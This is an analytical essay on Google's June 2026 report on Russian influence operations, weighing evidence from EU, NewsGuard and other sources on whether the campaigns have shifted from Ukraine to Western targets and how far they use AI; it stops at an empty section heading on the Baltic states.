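# Google's June 2026 report on Russian influence operations, and the evidence on their targets and their use of AI

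## What are Russian influence operations, and who runs them?

A Russian influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics in Russia's favour by deceiving people about who is speaking or what is true. The Russian state runs some of these operations, pays companies to run others, and benefits from more that volunteers carry out without orders. On 29 June 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google team that tracks state-backed hackers, criminals and influence operations, published a survey of these operations. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) reported that operations which had served the war in Ukraine almost exclusively since 2022 were returning to older targets, above all the United States, the EU and NATO, and that the operators were using generative AI more. It describes a "pro-Russia influence ecosystem", a term that covers activity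 that serves Moscow whether or not Moscow ordered it.

Institutions use different terms for these operations. Google prefers "information operation". The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), uses "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI). EEAS (2026) defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated and that may harm values, procedures and political processes. "Mostly non-illegal" is accurate, because publishing lies under a false name is often not a crime in itself. When the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains from a Russian campaign in September 2024, for example, it relied on money-laundering and trademark law.

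EEAS analysts count incidents, which are single actions carried out with intent to deceive, and group related incidents into campaigns. They can often tell from shared websites, accounts and habits that the same actor is behind many incidents, without knowing who that actor is. Deciding who is behind an operation, known as attribution, is a separate step and carries a stated degree of confidence. Of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, the EEAS attributed 29 per cent to Russia and 6 per cent to China. It did not attribute the other 65 per cent, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

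### Propaganda, spying and honest mistakes

Open propaganda differs from an influence operation in that the audience can see who is behind it. The state broadcaster RT, which began in 2005 as Russia Today, produces open propaganda under its own name, as do the state outlet Sputnik and Russian embassies. Russia sometimes combines the two. In 2025 the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, published false or unsubstantiated claims under its own name that the EU and NATO were plotting to destabilise Moldova, Serbia and Georgia, and covert networks then spread them. RT has also acted covertly. *Under the Radar* (Audinet and Gérard, 2024), a study of how the war reorganised Russia's influence apparatus, describes how Tenet, a Tennessee media company, covertly paid pro-Trump influencers out of a budget of about $10 million. US prosecutors charged two RT employees over it.

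Few of the channels investigators see are openly state-run. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in the EEAS's 2025 cases, Russian and Chinese together, 9.5 per cent were official or state-controlled and 4.5 per cent had covert links to a state. The EEAS calls the remaining 86 per cent "state-aligned" because they keep appearing alongside known state channels, though nobody has shown who runs them.

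The same hackers sometimes carry out both espionage, which collects secrets, and influence operations, which need an audience. Google's *Fog of War* (2023) describes a Russian group, Coldriver, that normally tricks officials and academics in NATO countries into revealing their passwords. In 2022 a website published emails that the group had stolen from leading supporters of Brexit, and suggested that these people were secretly making decisions for the country. Researchers call this a hack-and-leak operation, in which the theft becomes part of an influence operation once the stolen material is published.

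False claims made in good faith fall outside the definition too. VIGINUM, the French state agency that watches for foreign digital interference, applies four tests: a potential threat to the nation's fundamental interests; plainly inaccurate or misleading content; spread that is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate; and direct or indirect involvement of a foreign state or other foreign body. Sharing a fake video with friends because you believe it fails at least the third test. Campaigns still depend on people who do this, and on some who know the claims are false. According to *Storm-1516*, an account from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Western politicians have relaunched Russian fabrications "unwittingly or opportunistically".

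People sometimes wrongly attribute opinions they dislike to Russian bots. In 2026 a claim spread that strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian search company, had silenced the bots behind online support for Germany's AfD, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the network-analysis company Graphika, found no notable decline in that support.

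### From active measures to the war in Ukraine

The KGB, the Soviet security service, called its covert political work abroad "active measures". Its officers forged documents, ran front groups and planted stories in foreign newspapers, including the 1980s rumour that American scientists had created the AIDS virus. Sadowski and Wahlstrom treat the present operations as active measures adapted to the internet.

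The best-known adaptation was the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who founded the Wagner mercenary group. It was part of a larger clandestine organisation called Project Lakhta. Audinet and Gérard date Lakhta to 2012 or 2013 and say that its first task was to go after journalists who were investigating Prigozhin. Its staff then created tens of thousands of fake profiles on Russian platforms to silence the domestic opposition. They later turned to foreign elections, most famously the 2016 American election, in which they posed as Americans on social media. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, also targeted that election, breaking into the Democratic National Committee. A less visible campaign, Secondary Infektion, whose name alludes to the AIDS rumour, spread forged documents through accounts that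 its operators used once and abandoned.

With the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Russian influence operations shifted their focus to Ukraine. Secondary Infektion switched to the war and has since gone dormant, while new campaigns began in support of the war effort. Google identified three aims in the first year, which were to undermine the Ukrainian government, fracture international support for it, and maintain Russians' support for the war. The third aim dominated on Google's own services, where the company disrupted more than 1,950 instances of Russian activity in 2022. The overwhelming majority came from the Internet Research Agency and a Russian consulting firm that Google labels Krymskybridge, both of which flooded YouTube with comments aimed at Russians. Because these figures cover only Google's services, they are weak evidence about other platforms.

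The EU acted first against Russia's overt state media. On 1 March 2022 its member states suspended the distribution of RT and Sputnik. RT's American channel closed after television providers dropped it, the British regulator revoked its UK licence, and a later freeze on its EU assets forced its Paris newsroom to close. Visits to Sputnik's French-language site fell from 12 million in January 2022 to 350,000 a year later, then recovered to 1.2 million by the end of 2023. Some of the recovery came from evading the ban. Audinet and Gérard list 25 mirror sites, which copied the banned sites at new addresses and which Europeans could mostly open without special software. RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, told Russian television in April 2022 that "we now move along partisan paths", describing how RT opened YouTube channels under other names and used them until somebody noticed. The two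 outlets lost most of their European audience because of the ban, which also pushed RT towards covert methods.

After Prigozhin's mutiny in June 2023, the Russian authorities raided his media group, which closed within the week, and he died in a plane crash that August. Several of his organisation's foreign branches kept operating. Accounts in Mali and the Central African Republic that fell silent on the day he died were posting again two weeks later.

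### Who gives the orders and who does the work

No single office runs all of this. At least three parts of the Russian state commission operations, each with its own contractors.

The Presidential Administration, Vladimir Putin's executive office, has the best-documented role. In a 2024 affidavit, US investigators alleged that it directed three Russian organisations, the Social Design Agency (SDA), Structura and ANO Dialog, and named its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko, as the official in charge. The affidavit drew on the operators' own meeting notes and project proposals, which makes it stronger evidence than most government statements. The companies' finances are also consistent with the allegation. Audinet and Gérard found no public contracts, but Structura's revenue rose by 595 per cent and the SDA's by 309 per cent between 2021 and 2022, the year the two companies launched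 their largest campaign. In *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, Lyndell (2026) found that the people working on Europe included Foreign Ministry officials, Security Council staff and alumni of the Foreign Ministry's university, MGIMO. The Insider (2026) reported that the EU imposed sanctions on 24 SDA employees in November 2026.

The SDA is a public relations firm that has to please a client. When 2.4 gigabytes of its files leaked in 2024, the scholar Thomas Rid concluded that its main aim was to persuade Russian bureaucrats that it was effective, so that they would renew its budget. The boasts in its documents are therefore weak evidence of its effectiveness. The SDA does not seem to have become less important to the Kremlin since then. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg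 report based on 73 further leaked files that run to April 2026, describes the agency as a "central node".

The GRU has uniformed troops for influence operations. CheckFirst's *Unveiling GRU's Information Operations Troops with OSINT and Medals* reconstructs part of their chain of command from 118 photographs of badges, patches and pennants. This method cannot show how many officers serve or what they have done. In CISA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, the FBI and two other American agencies hold another GRU formation, Unit 29155, responsible for attempted coups, sabotage, assassination attempts and influence operations across Europe.

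The GRU also works through a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. American officials announced sanctions at the end of 2024 in the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*. They said that the GRU had directed and funded the Center and paid for a network of at least 100 fake news sites, but published no evidence for this. Two years later, hackers released data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a former American policeman living in Russia. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, written for the German newsroom Correctiv, reported that the files confirm that the Center financed Dougan's work. The leak thus supports the claim that the Center funded Dougan, but the American statement remains important evidence that the GRU was behind the Center.

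The SVR took over much of Prigozhin's foreign business. A consortium of journalists obtained 1,431 pages of internal papers from a network whose staff call it "the Company". According to Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine*, the SVR supervises this network, which has operations from Mali to Bolivia. Forbidden Stories' *Russian agents* dates the SVR's control to December 2023. The papers mention the SVR repeatedly, and sources in European intelligence agencies confirmed the takeover, according to IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026). Other parts of the business went elsewhere, including to African Initiative, a news agency that employs former Lakhta staff. The Insider identified its director as an agent of the FSB, the domestic security service.

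State media supply themes and an audience, and sometimes, as with Tenet, the operatives. Other participants may not have been hired by anyone. Sadowski and Wahlstrom judge some hacktivists, hackers who claim a political motive, to be probable third parties that support Russia's interests. Other hacktivists are fronts, such as the persona XakNet Team, which GTIG attributes to the GRU. Foreign politicians, activists and journalists also help, for money or from conviction. All these participants react to the same events and official talking points, so their output can look coordinated when it is not. Sadowski and Wahlstrom consider real coordination the less common case.

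### Four campaigns and their names

Four campaigns recur throughout the evidence, each with several names because several teams found it independently.

The SDA and Structura run Doppelganger, a campaign that copies the websites of real news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and fills the copies with forged articles. The companies also run RRN, a related project that uses invented news brands, which some investigators count as part of the same campaign.

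Storm-1516, also known as CopyCop or False Façade, stages false accusations, often on video with amateur actors, and spreads them through fake outlets and paid influencers. VIGINUM documented 77 of its operations up to March 2025. Official statements on who runs it have varied. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) states that Russia created it for its information war, but says only that it is "reportedly linked" to a network of individuals and organisations in Russia, some of them close to the government. In March 2026 the EEAS listed the campaign as Russia-aligned and unattributed. That September, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described it as publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence. Dougan, whom Correctiv calls its presumed architect, links it to the Center for Geopolitical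 Expertise.

Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka or Storm-1679, makes short videos that imitate media reports, using stolen logos and cloned voices. The Pravda network, which VIGINUM named Portal Kombat, republishes Russian state media and Telegram posts in many languages on sites that pose as news aggregators. The EEAS regards both as aligned with Russia but does not attribute either to a specific actor.

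### The investigators

Each body that studies these campaigns sees a different part of them. GTIG can observe abuse of Google's products and draws on the security firm Mandiant, which Google owns. VIGINUM concentrates on threats to French public debate. The EEAS looks more widely, but it warns that its cases are a selective sample. In 2025, 88 per cent of the material it recorded came from X, partly because X gives researchers easier access to data than its rivals.

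Graphika sells its monitoring to companies. NewsGuard, another American firm, rates the reliability of news sites and tracks false claims, as in its report *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*. It also sells its data to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in what chatbots get wrong. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, uses publicly available information and has followed the Pravda network closely. Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center named Storm-1516. OpenAI and Anthropic have evidence that outsiders lack because they can read what operators type into their models, but they cannot track anyone who switches to an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines.

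## What exactly did Google report in June 2026?

Sadowski and Wahlstrom write that pro-Russia influence activity is "gradually pivoting back" to the aims it served before the war in Ukraine. They present this shift as an observation but are more cautious about its consequences. They write that it "likely signals" more attention to places outside Ukraine, and that operations against the EU, NATO and other leading targets "may intensify". They give no timeframe for either forecast.

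Google expects Russian operations in support of the war to continue, and predicts that Ukraine will stay a priority even after a peace agreement. It calls the renewed pursuit of older aims "concurrent". The report's opening sentence makes a stronger claim, that the ecosystem has already "evolved from a tool of war back into a global strategic asset", as if the change were complete. Nothing later in the text supports this, so the report is better read as describing a gradual change.

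GTIG also argues that Russia learned from the war. Operators in Ukraine could quickly see what worked and adjust, and GTIG expects them to apply those lessons elsewhere. It adds that "new and different actors", which it doesn't name, have taken up influence tactics. The two authors conclude from these trends that the Kremlin probably regards such operations as cheap and successful. This conclusion is about what officials in Moscow believe, not whether the operations work, and contractors such as the Social Design Agency have an interest in officials believing that they do.

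### Aims and targets

GTIG sorts the motives behind the activity into five categories, then condenses them into a strategy with global, regional and domestic goals. Globally, Russia wants to weaken the West's leading position and improve its own. In nearby countries, it wants to keep or recover its dominance. At home, the Kremlin wants to keep the regime stable, so it also targets Russians.

The United States and Europe are the top targets of Russia's covert operations, which aim to unsettle politics inside Western countries and to divide those countries from one another. GTIG ranks the United States first among Russia's perceived adversaries, followed by NATO and the EU as embodiments of the collective West. The ranking is based on Moscow's perceptions rather than the number of operations or money spent, so the United States could rank first even in a year when operators put more work into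 Germany or Moldova.

The former Soviet republics, where Moscow claims a sphere of influence, come next after the West, followed by the Middle East and Africa, where GTIG thinks covert operations probably support Russia's other ventures. State media produce material for audiences on six continents, although sanctions have limited how much they make and where it appears. Covert operators mostly keep to the West and Russia's neighbours and turn to the Middle East and Africa only intermittently, which Sadowski and Wahlstrom take as a sign that resources are finite.

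If the operators' resources are finite, a pivot should mean either that they are doing less about Ukraine than they did in 2023 or that they have received more money and staff. Google's June 2026 report does not say which, and the answer would matter a good deal to a government deciding how worried to be.

Certain events attract operations wherever they happen, although operators mostly focus on elections in countries they already target. They target the Olympic Games because Russia treats the Games as a matter of national prestige and has faced bans from taking part. They also exploit sudden crises, such as the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, and tend to fit them to themes they already use. GTIG therefore considers past campaigns a helpful guide to which events operators will exploit.

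### Five tactics

GTIG describes five tactics, which it calls a sample. One is generative AI, which operators use for planning, research and making content. Another, which GTIG labels "narrative resonance", is to take an existing dispute in a society and give each side material that fits its views. Operators who do this don't have to persuade anyone of anything new. GTIG says only that the method "potentially" increases engagement and impact.

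Operators also combine hacking with messaging. For instance, they have released wiper malware, which destroys the data on a victim's computers, while defacing websites with false announcements of surrender. They steal documents, sometimes alter them, and publish them through an invented persona. GTIG suggests that in some cases they may spy on a person partly so that the victim will find out and be frightened.

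Google's report does not make clear how often hacking and influence operations go together. Its passage on tactics says influence campaigns "frequently coincide" with destructive cyberattacks, while a later passage calls spying groups' use of influence methods "less frequent". Both could be true, since destroying data and stealing it are different activities, but the report gives no figure for either.

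Operators use the remaining two tactics to reach an audience. They imitate the media, either by copying the name and look of a real outlet or by inventing one that poses as independent. They also message people directly by email, SMS and messaging apps, sometimes alongside a social media campaign.

### The ten dynamics

The longest part of the report describes ten "dynamics", or general patterns in how the ecosystem behaves. Several concern its durability. There are always large campaigns, and when one goes quiet others replace it, as Operation Overload and its contemporaries did after Secondary Infektion. Operators also keep going after they are exposed. Doppelganger and the state media change web addresses when their sites are blocked, and other operators keep using accounts that investigators have identified. A persona from NAEBC, an older campaign aimed at the United States, mocked its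 own unmasking, and XakNet Team did the same when Mandiant tied it to the GRU.

Established channels also promote new ones to their followers. JokerDNR, a hacktivist persona, promoted another persona, Solntsepek, when Solntsepek opened a Telegram channel to publish people's private details, and again when it began to claim hacks. GTIG links Solntsepek to APT44, a hacking group sponsored by a GRU unit. A new channel can therefore start with followers, which helps explain why removing one account or site achieves little.

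Two more of the dynamics concern hackers. One is that spying groups use influence methods, and GTIG's main example is Coldriver's 2022 leak of Brexit supporters' emails. The leak website was called "Very English Coop d'Etat", according to Computing's *Russian hackers behind new Brexit leak website, says Google*. It published messages to and from the former MI6 chief Richard Dearlove, among others, and alleged a "deep state" plot to replace Theresa May with Boris Johnson as prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Russia hacked ex-MI6 chief's emails* put the total at more than 22,000 emails. They included schemes, such as one to hire former MI6 operatives to spy on opponents of Brexit, but the article described them as closer to *Dad's Army*, the television comedy about bumbling wartime volunteers, than to a deep state. This kind of leak is hard to rebut because it can use authentic documents to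 support a false story.

GTIG says that Coldriver was trying to deepen divisions in British politics but does not claim that it succeeded. The UK Government's *UK exposes attempted Russian cyber interference in politics and democratic processes*, issued in December 2023, stated that FSB officers operate the group and that its attempts to interfere in British democracy had failed. A government has its own reasons for saying that such attempts failed, and the statement did not explain how anyone had measured this.

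A claimed hack can serve as influence even if no serious hack took place. In February 2026, PalachPro, which calls itself a hacktivist group, claimed to have broken into a Ukrainian government portal, and it posted screenshots. Ukraine's government had previously noted that the portal does not store the kind of data in question, so GTIG thinks the group was probably exaggerating the threat. Cybersecurity Help's *CERT-UA warns of phishing campaign using GitHub and malware* reported that Ukraine's computer emergency team had also linked the PalachPro Telegram channel to phishing emails that began in January. The emails posed as messages from Ukrainian authorities, urged people to update their mobile apps and delivered programs that steal data. The people behind the channel may well exaggerate some intrusions while attempting others.

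Hacktivists also influence people directly, because their attacks draw attention to their messages. NoName057(16), which appeared after the 2022 invasion, mainly carries out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. GTIG lists the 2026 Winter Olympics in Italy, the French National Assembly and German transport among the group's targets. These attacks rarely do lasting damage, but they get news coverage that includes the group's complaint about Western support for Kyiv.

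GTIG calls NoName057(16) "self-proclaimed" hacktivists and leaves their relation to the Russian state open. American prosecutors had already gone further in December 2025, alleging in *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups* that the group was a "state-sanctioned project". They said its members included several employees of an organisation that the Russian president had created by order in 2018, ostensibly to monitor the safety of the internet for young people. According to the prosecutors, employees built the network behind the group's attack software, and volunteers around the world ran the software on their own computers. The group allegedly published a daily leaderboard and paid the most active volunteers in cryptocurrency. The woman charged pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, one of GTIG's leading examples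 of hacktivism is much more closely tied to the Russian state than the term "hacktivism" suggests.

Google describes the targeting of Russians at home as a separate dynamic. Before the March 2024 presidential election, a group that GTIG calls UNC5101 registered web domains and tried to mislead opposition voters about the time of a protest against Putin.

GTIG also says the Russian government can turn the whole ecosystem to one issue, as it did with the invasion, while single campaigns respond to smaller events on their own. GTIG's example of a smaller response is Portal Kombat, the Pravda network, which briefly took up a Russian drone incursion into Poland while other covert operations were doing the same. Cybersecurity Help's *Pro-Russian networks exploit drone incursions to undermine EU support for Ukraine* summarised GTIG's earlier study of the episode. At least three Russian drones had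 entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and GTIG found that Doppelganger and an outlet called Niezależny Dziennik Polityczny also took up the subject. In another of the ten dynamics, GTIG warns that real coordination is less common than it looks, so this overlap may not reflect a joint plan.

The last two dynamics concern the division of labour. GTIG cites the American sanctions of late 2024 as evidence that the state media do covert work. The sanctions indicated that RT had run covert influence operations, some of them for the intelligence services. GTIG adds that RT employees "reportedly" dealt with a hacktivist group called RaHDit, which has claimed to work with several other such groups. That second link is weak because it depends partly on the hackers' own claims.

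The Russian state also pays contractors for skills and labour. NTC Vulkan, a Russian IT contractor, supplied tools and support to the GRU unit behind APT44. The Doppelganger contractors, by contrast, carry out the deception themselves, which puts some distance between the Kremlin and the result.

### The evidence for a pivot

GTIG supports its thesis with these examples and its analysts' judgement. It doesn't count operations by target or aim, for 2026 or any earlier year, or explain how its analysts decided what a given operation was for. Google has published figures of this kind before. Its *Fog of War* study counted the Russian activity it had disrupted in 2022, and a few months later a Google security engineer reported that nearly 60 per cent of Russian-backed phishing campaigns were targeting Ukraine, according to CyberScoop's *Russia's digital warriors adapt to support the war effort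 in Ukraine*. Phishing is a way of stealing passwords, so that figure is weak evidence about influence operations. Comparable figures for influence operations in 2023 and 2026 would help considerably in showing a pivot. GTIG may have such figures and have chosen not to publish them.

The dates of the examples give little support for a pivot away from Ukraine. The Coldriver leak, the clearest case of meddling in a Western country's politics, came in April 2022, two months into the full-scale invasion, when the focus on Ukraine was supposedly at its height. Both 2026 operations relate to Ukraine. PalachPro targeted a Ukrainian portal, and NoName057(16) attacked websites linked to the Winter Olympics. The Moscow Times' *Italy Says It Thwarted Russian Cyberattacks Targeting Winter Olympics* (2026) quoted the group as saying it acted because Italy supported "Ukrainian terrorists". The attacks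 affected about 120 sites, including those of hotels in Cortina d'Ampezzo, and the Italian foreign minister's office said it had neutralised them. Sadowski and Wahlstrom come closest to an example of the pivot when they remark that Operation Overload and other campaigns that began because of the war have since served aims beyond it, but they give no specific instance.

The claim itself is also hard to test. One of the three wartime aims that Google identified in 2023 was to fracture international support for Ukraine, which requires influencing people in countries such as Germany, Italy and the United States. An operation aimed at a Western audience may therefore be part of the war effort, the older project of weakening the West, or both, since dividing NATO serves each aim. The pivot that GTIG describes is a change of purpose, so counting operations by country would not detect it. Researchers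 would have to read the messages and sort them by purpose, then do the same for earlier years.

The claim may still be right. GTIG's analysts have followed these campaigns for years and have access that outsiders lack, so their impression that the subject matter is changing deserves some weight. But it is still an impression, and it comes from a company that sells threat intelligence and offers readers a demonstration at the top of the same page.

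GTIG gives less evidence for its claim about AI. It devotes only a few sentences to the subject, names no operator that uses AI and describes no item made with it. None of the ten dynamics mentions AI. The strength of the claim also varies. In one place GTIG describes "industrial-scale" use of generative models across spying, crime and influence operations, but in the conclusion it says only that pro-Russia actors are "increasingly experimenting" with AI. It refers readers to a separate series for more detail. The edition then current, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), had reported in May that AI had given influence campaigns no "breakthrough capabilities".

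### The press coverage

Summaries that appeared the next day made firmer claims than the original. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026), which credited the technology site The Register, stated that Russian operations, "initially focused on Ukraine", had "expanded their scope" to the United States and Europe. It omitted the qualifiers "gradually", "likely" and "may". It also got the history backwards, since GTIG describes a return to targets that Russian operators had pursued long before 2022. The Internet Research Agency was posing as Americans in 2016.

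Mitchell (2026), in *Google says Russia shifts influence focus beyond Ukraine*, gave a more accurate account, reporting that Ukraine remains a priority. He was less exact in calling the growing use of AI "a key finding", since GTIG mentions it only briefly. He also listed shaping military and political outcomes as one of Russia's five aims, whereas GTIG treats military and political objectives as what all five categories serve.

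The most serious error is a sentence SC Media added at the end of its summary, stating that Russian cyber groups were "now extensively using" AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini to develop malware, set up infrastructure and create lures. Damore repeated it for the outlet's British readers in *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe*. Readers of either piece would naturally take it for one of Google's findings, but Sadowski and Wahlstrom mention neither ChatGPT nor Gemini and say nothing about using AI to write malware.

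The sentence probably goes back to a different investigation. *GREYVIBE*, Hassan Nejad's study for the security company WithSecure, describes a Russian-speaking group that has been breaking into Ukrainian computers and phones since at least August 2025. Its methods include emails impersonating Ukrainian officials and fake websites for Ukrainian adult clubs, which infected soldiers' devices. Hassan Nejad found strong signs that the group had used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram to make its lures, write its malware and set up its servers. SC Media named the same three uses and two of the same products. The match is circumstantial, but no other source in the coverage fits as well.

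If the sentence came from there, it generalized from one group to "Russian cyber groups". WithSecure rates the group's sophistication as low to moderate, suspects it has ties to ordinary cybercrime and cannot say how it relates to the Russian state. The group gathers intelligence and does not try to sway opinion. Its victims are mainly in Ukraine, although according to the same summaries Russia's attention had moved away from that country.

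## Does other evidence show that the targets have changed?

When people say that Russian influence operations have shifted towards the West, they may mean that a larger share of the operations target the West, that a larger number do, or that the operations against it have a new purpose. Any one of these can be true without the others. The table below uses invented numbers. The first row is a starting year, and each other row is one way the next year might go.

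| Invented example | Operations against Ukraine | Operations against the West | Western share of the total | Western operations unrelated to the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 80 | 20 | 20% | 5 |
| Work on Ukraine halves | 40 | 20 | 33% | 5 |
| Everything doubles | 160 | 40 | 20% | 10 |
| Only the aims change | 80 | 20 | 20% | 15 |

If operators halve their work on Ukraine, the Western share rises from a fifth to a third, although Western countries face no more operations than before. If operators double all their work, Western countries face twice as many operations, but their share stays at a fifth. In the last row, neither count changes, but operators change their aim, for example from cutting aid to Ukraine to discrediting NATO. Someone would have to read the messages to notice this. Google's claim is closest to the last row, because GTIG describes a return to pre-war aims.

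The EEAS estimated that Operation Overload made more than 700 videos in 2025, sometimes 20 in a day, and judged that its activity had increased significantly. Nearly half of its impersonation videos dealt with Moldova and Armenia, so France, Germany and Ukraine made up a smaller share of its targets than in earlier years. But because the campaign was more active overall, the number of videos about France could still have risen.

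### The EU's incident counts

The EEAS has the broadest count. Its analysts linked the 540 incidents of 2025 to about 10,500 websites, social media accounts and other channels. Ukraine was a target in 112 incidents, France in 107, Moldova in 94, Germany in 71, the United States in 51 and Britain in 36. Armenia came next, with 18.

The EEAS calls Ukraine the primary target, which is right if one compares countries, though France was only five incidents behind. The picture changes if the EU counts as a single target. Seven EU members are among the fifteen most targeted countries, and their figures add up to 247, more than twice Ukraine's. That sum overstates the gap somewhat, because some incidents count against several countries at once. (The figures for all fifteen countries add up to 599, which is more than the number of incidents.)

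The ranking also combines Russian and Chinese activity. Some of the incidents against the US are probably Chinese, since the EEAS describes a pro-Beijing network that posted cartoons targeting both the EU and the US.

Another distortion probably makes Ukraine's figure too low. The EEAS notes that many incidents against Ukraine and Eastern Europe take place on Telegram, but its data comes overwhelmingly from X. The data also does not cover every region or language.

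Comparing years is harder still. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the EEAS had investigated 750 incidents between December 2022 and November 2023, and that Ukraine was again the most targeted country. The total for 2025 was 28 per cent lower, but the EEAS wrote that attacks had become more frequent and more intense. Both can be true, because the totals include only incidents on which an analyst opened a case. They therefore cannot show whether Russia is doing more or less. Ukraine's first place in both periods is somewhat better evidence about Russia's targets, though its lead in 2025 was narrow.

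According to the EEAS, Russia's budget for state-controlled media was due to rise by 7 per cent in 2026, to 146.3 billion roubles, or about €1.56 billion. Russia may therefore be able to do more in the West without doing less in Ukraine. However, the figure covers state media, and funding for covert contractors such as the Social Design Agency may have changed differently.

The EEAS and Google disagree about the direction of the change. The EEAS judged that during 2025 Russian campaigns moved "from a parallel focus on the EU and the United States" to a concentration on Europe. Google describes a shift from an almost exclusive focus on Ukraine back to older targets, with the United States ranked first among them. The two accounts could be partly reconciled if Russia turned back towards the United States in the first half of 2026, after the period the EEAS studied. But they would still differ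 on the starting point, because the EEAS thinks Russia was already focusing on both the EU and the United States before 2025.

### Two pictures of Storm-1516

A count of a single campaign avoids some of these problems, because the analysts are at least following the same operators from year to year. *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, NewsGuard, 2026) lists 34 false claims that Storm-1516 had made against France and Germany since January 2025, compared with 12 in 2024. The 34 claims cover almost fourteen months, and 30 of them date from 2025, of which 17 concerned France, 12 Germany and one both. The number rose from 12 in the first half of 2025 to 18 in the second. Claims against the United States fell from 11 in 2024 to one in 2025.

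These numbers are small, and they depend on which claims NewsGuard's analysts happened to find and whether they counted two similar stories as one claim or two. Even so, a rise from 12 to 30 is too large to be explained by such choices. But much of it may reflect the growth of the whole operation. The EEAS found that Storm-1516's sources almost doubled their output in 2025. If claims had doubled everywhere, France and Germany would have gone from 12 to 24 without any change in priorities, and a change of target would explain only about six claims. This estimate is rough because the two organisations measured different things, but it suggests that NewsGuard's figures are better evidence that activity against France and Germany increased than that the two countries received a larger share of it.

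Ukraine also remained a target. Huet and colleagues counted 25 claims that directly targeted Ukraine in 2025, more than the number against France or Germany individually.

The EEAS studied the same campaign in the same year but emphasized different countries. It found that Storm-1516 focused on Armenia from April 2025, turned increasingly to Moldova as that country's autumn parliamentary election approached, and then returned mostly to Armenia. Huet and colleagues at NewsGuard compared France, Germany, Ukraine and the United States, and gave no figures for Moldova or Armenia. The operation grew so much that it may well have turned more to France and Germany, as NewsGuard's account suggests, and also to Moldova and Armenia, as the EEAS's charts suggest.

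The figures for Operation Overload are also hard to interpret. NewsGuard counted 57 of its videos against France and Germany in the first two months of 2026, already more than the 45 it had counted for 2025. The EEAS estimated that the campaign produced over 700 videos in 2025, of which 45 would be about 6 per cent. That percentage is unreliable, because NewsGuard and the EEAS may not have been collecting the same videos. But the rise in NewsGuard's count is steep, and it fits the idea that pressure on Western Europe was growing in early 2026.

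### Drones over Poland

Individual cases can provide some evidence of aims, which the counts cannot. On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace* reported that Poland detected 19 incursions, Polish and NATO forces shot down at least three drones, and debris damaged a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. Pro-Kremlin accounts called the incident a Ukrainian "false flag", an attack staged to blame someone else.

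GTIG studied how three pro-Russia campaigns used the incident, and Defence24's *Drones over Poland* summarises what each published. Portal Kombat, also known as the Pravda network, questioned in one article whether the drones had the range to reach Poland from Russia. In another, it accused Polish and Baltic leaders of exaggerating the threat to wreck talks between Washington and Moscow, and suggested that the footage in the Polish media was fake.

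Doppelganger adapted its message to each country. On a Polish-language site, Polski Kompas, it said that Poles did not support their government's policy on Ukraine, and that the policy strained the budget and endangered the country. On a German-language site, Deutsche Intelligenz, it said that Europe was overreacting in order to frighten people into accepting a conflict with Russia. The third campaign, Niezależny Dziennik Polityczny ("Independent Political Daily"), has long targeted Poland and NATO. It described Poland's response as "war hysteria" meant to distract people from problems at home.

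GTIG saw four overlapping aims in this material: to improve Russia's image, to blame NATO and the West, to reduce Poles' trust in their government, and to weaken support for Ukraine. Only the last is specific to the war, but many of the articles are hard to assign to a single aim. The Polski Kompas article, for example, attacked the Polish government over its Ukraine policy, so it served at least two.

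Polish observers also described the campaign in different ways. *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland*, a study from PISM, a Warsaw foreign-policy institute, reports that accounts known for spreading Russian disinformation had begun before the incursion to warn of a Ukrainian provocation that would drag Poland into the war. This description centres on Ukraine. The Council for Resilience (2025), which advises the Polish foreign minister on disinformation, said two days after the incursion that the campaign was directed at Western unity and trust in democratic institutions. A proper test of Google's claim requires sorting these messages by purpose, but many would fit more than one category, so the result would depend a good deal on the sorting rules.

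Cybersecurity Help reported that, besides the Polish case, GTIG had seen similar stories after drone sightings near Danish airports and airbases, violations of Romanian and Estonian airspace, and balloon flights that disrupted air traffic in Lithuania.

### The Baltic states

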